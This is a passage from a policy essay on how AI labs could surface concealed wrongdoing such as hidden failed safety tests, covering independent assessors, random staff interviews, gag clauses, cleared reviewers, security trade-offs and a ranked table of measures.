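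Labs mostly use something closer to the old system in Gujarat, in that they decide which evaluators to let in. Koch notes that an evaluator who upsets OpenAI may lose access next time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it has the final say over what goes into its own safety documents. METR published a report on those terms and said OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside findings.

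The labs have promised more outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic offered to let evaluators verify its safety practices, as Nolan reported. This could reveal much more than testing a finished model. The same month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) recounts that Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sam Altman had already called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. But OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact two days after the signing, which makes it harder to know what such access would mean.

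Interviews could be as valuable as documents. If METR picks testers at random for private meetings, they don't stand out the way a tester who requests a meeting would. They also have to answer direct questions, and some people who would never volunteer information won't lie when asked.

Random interviews work far better in a small lab. If only nine employees know of the wrongdoing and an assessor interviews ten employees at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the nine is 89% in a lab of 50 but under 2% in a lab of 5,000. Even 100 interviews at the large lab would raise the chance to only 17%. An assessor there needs the access lists and test logs to find people who know, and six days may not be enough to read them.

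### Gag clauses and secret projects

A lab can stop using contracts that forbid criticism. Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, a few months after OpenAI's terms became public. Meta has instead enforced such restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

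Removing these clauses does a lab little harm, because a separate confidentiality agreement can still protect its code and model weights. Removal matters more as staff turnover increases and former employees become a larger share of the people who know about the wrongdoing. But changing contracts doesn't help people disclose a failed test if they never saw it.

A lab could appoint a cleared reviewer for every restricted project. The reviewer could read the project's test results but would report to the board instead of to the project's leaders. If executives told the testers that another team had retested the model, the reviewer could ask for that team's results. The board would also need a complete list of restricted projects, since leaders could otherwise keep a project from being reviewed by leaving it off.

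Governments do something similar with inspectors general, officials who can investigate secret programmes, but this has not always protected the people who report to them. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who spoke out before Snowden, took his complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general. The government later charged him under the Espionage Act, though the case largely collapsed. A reviewer is useful only if the people who bring information are safe and the reviewer can escalate what they report.

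### Trade secrets and security

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that executives fear support for whistleblowers would let staff release trade secrets at will. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied on similar grounds against laws with whistleblower protections, The Information reported, although Anthropic supported California's SB 53.

The objection hardly applies to several of these measures. A hotline, a named duty and a line to the board all keep the information inside the company. Publishing the whistleblowing policy reveals no technical secrets. Internal channels that work may reduce leaks. James Ball, the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, says whistleblowers usually approach the press only after official channels have failed.

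Outside assessors, pooled reports and cleared reviewers create a security risk, because a spy could bribe or hack each new person with access. A reviewer who could read every restricted project would be an especially attractive target. Labs can limit the risk by giving each reviewer only a few projects and showing them results without the dangerous details. An assessor who needs to see the model's answers can read them on a secure machine inside the lab.

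Some risk would remain. For the most sensitive projects, it may justify using government officials with security clearances instead of a private group, but not going without an independent reader. The lab already trusts the six testers with the same material, so adding a seventh carefully chosen person increases the danger only modestly.

### Which measures matter most

This ranking goes by strength of evidence, which isn't the same as likely benefit. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

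| Measure | What it mainly improves | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessors whom the lab neither picks nor pays | People who know; recognition; exposure | A randomised trial with pollution auditors |
| 2. Rewards | Willingness to tell a regulator | Fraud records and court rulings |
| 3. Hotlines | Internal disclosure | Correlations across hundreds of companies |
| 4. A named duty to report | Diffusion of responsibility | Staged thefts |
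| 5. Limits on gag clauses | Willingness of former staff to speak | A few cases, chiefly OpenAI's |
| 6. Board access and incident reports | Whether a report reaches someone independent | Individual cases |
| 7. Pooled reports | The risk of being first | Mostly theory |
| 8. Cleared reviewers | People who know about restricted work | Mostly reasoning from government practice |

In a lab of 50 where everybody has heard about a failed test, the difficulty is finding someone safe to tell. The hotline may go to a founder's friend, and colleagues may recognise the caller from the details. EU law requires internal reporting channels only at organisations with 50 or more staff, so a slightly smaller lab could have none. Rewards, outside assessors and contracts that leave people free to talk after they quit would help most here. Pooling reports could also work well, because so many people could supply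 the second one.

In a lab of 5,000 where only nine people know about a test, a hotline open to everyone may still receive no calls about it. A large lab most needs a named person who must report the result, and a cleared reviewer or assessor who can find it without a tip. The evidence for reviewers is very different from the evidence for assessors, so a lab that can fund only one should start with an independent assessor and give them access to the restricted projects.
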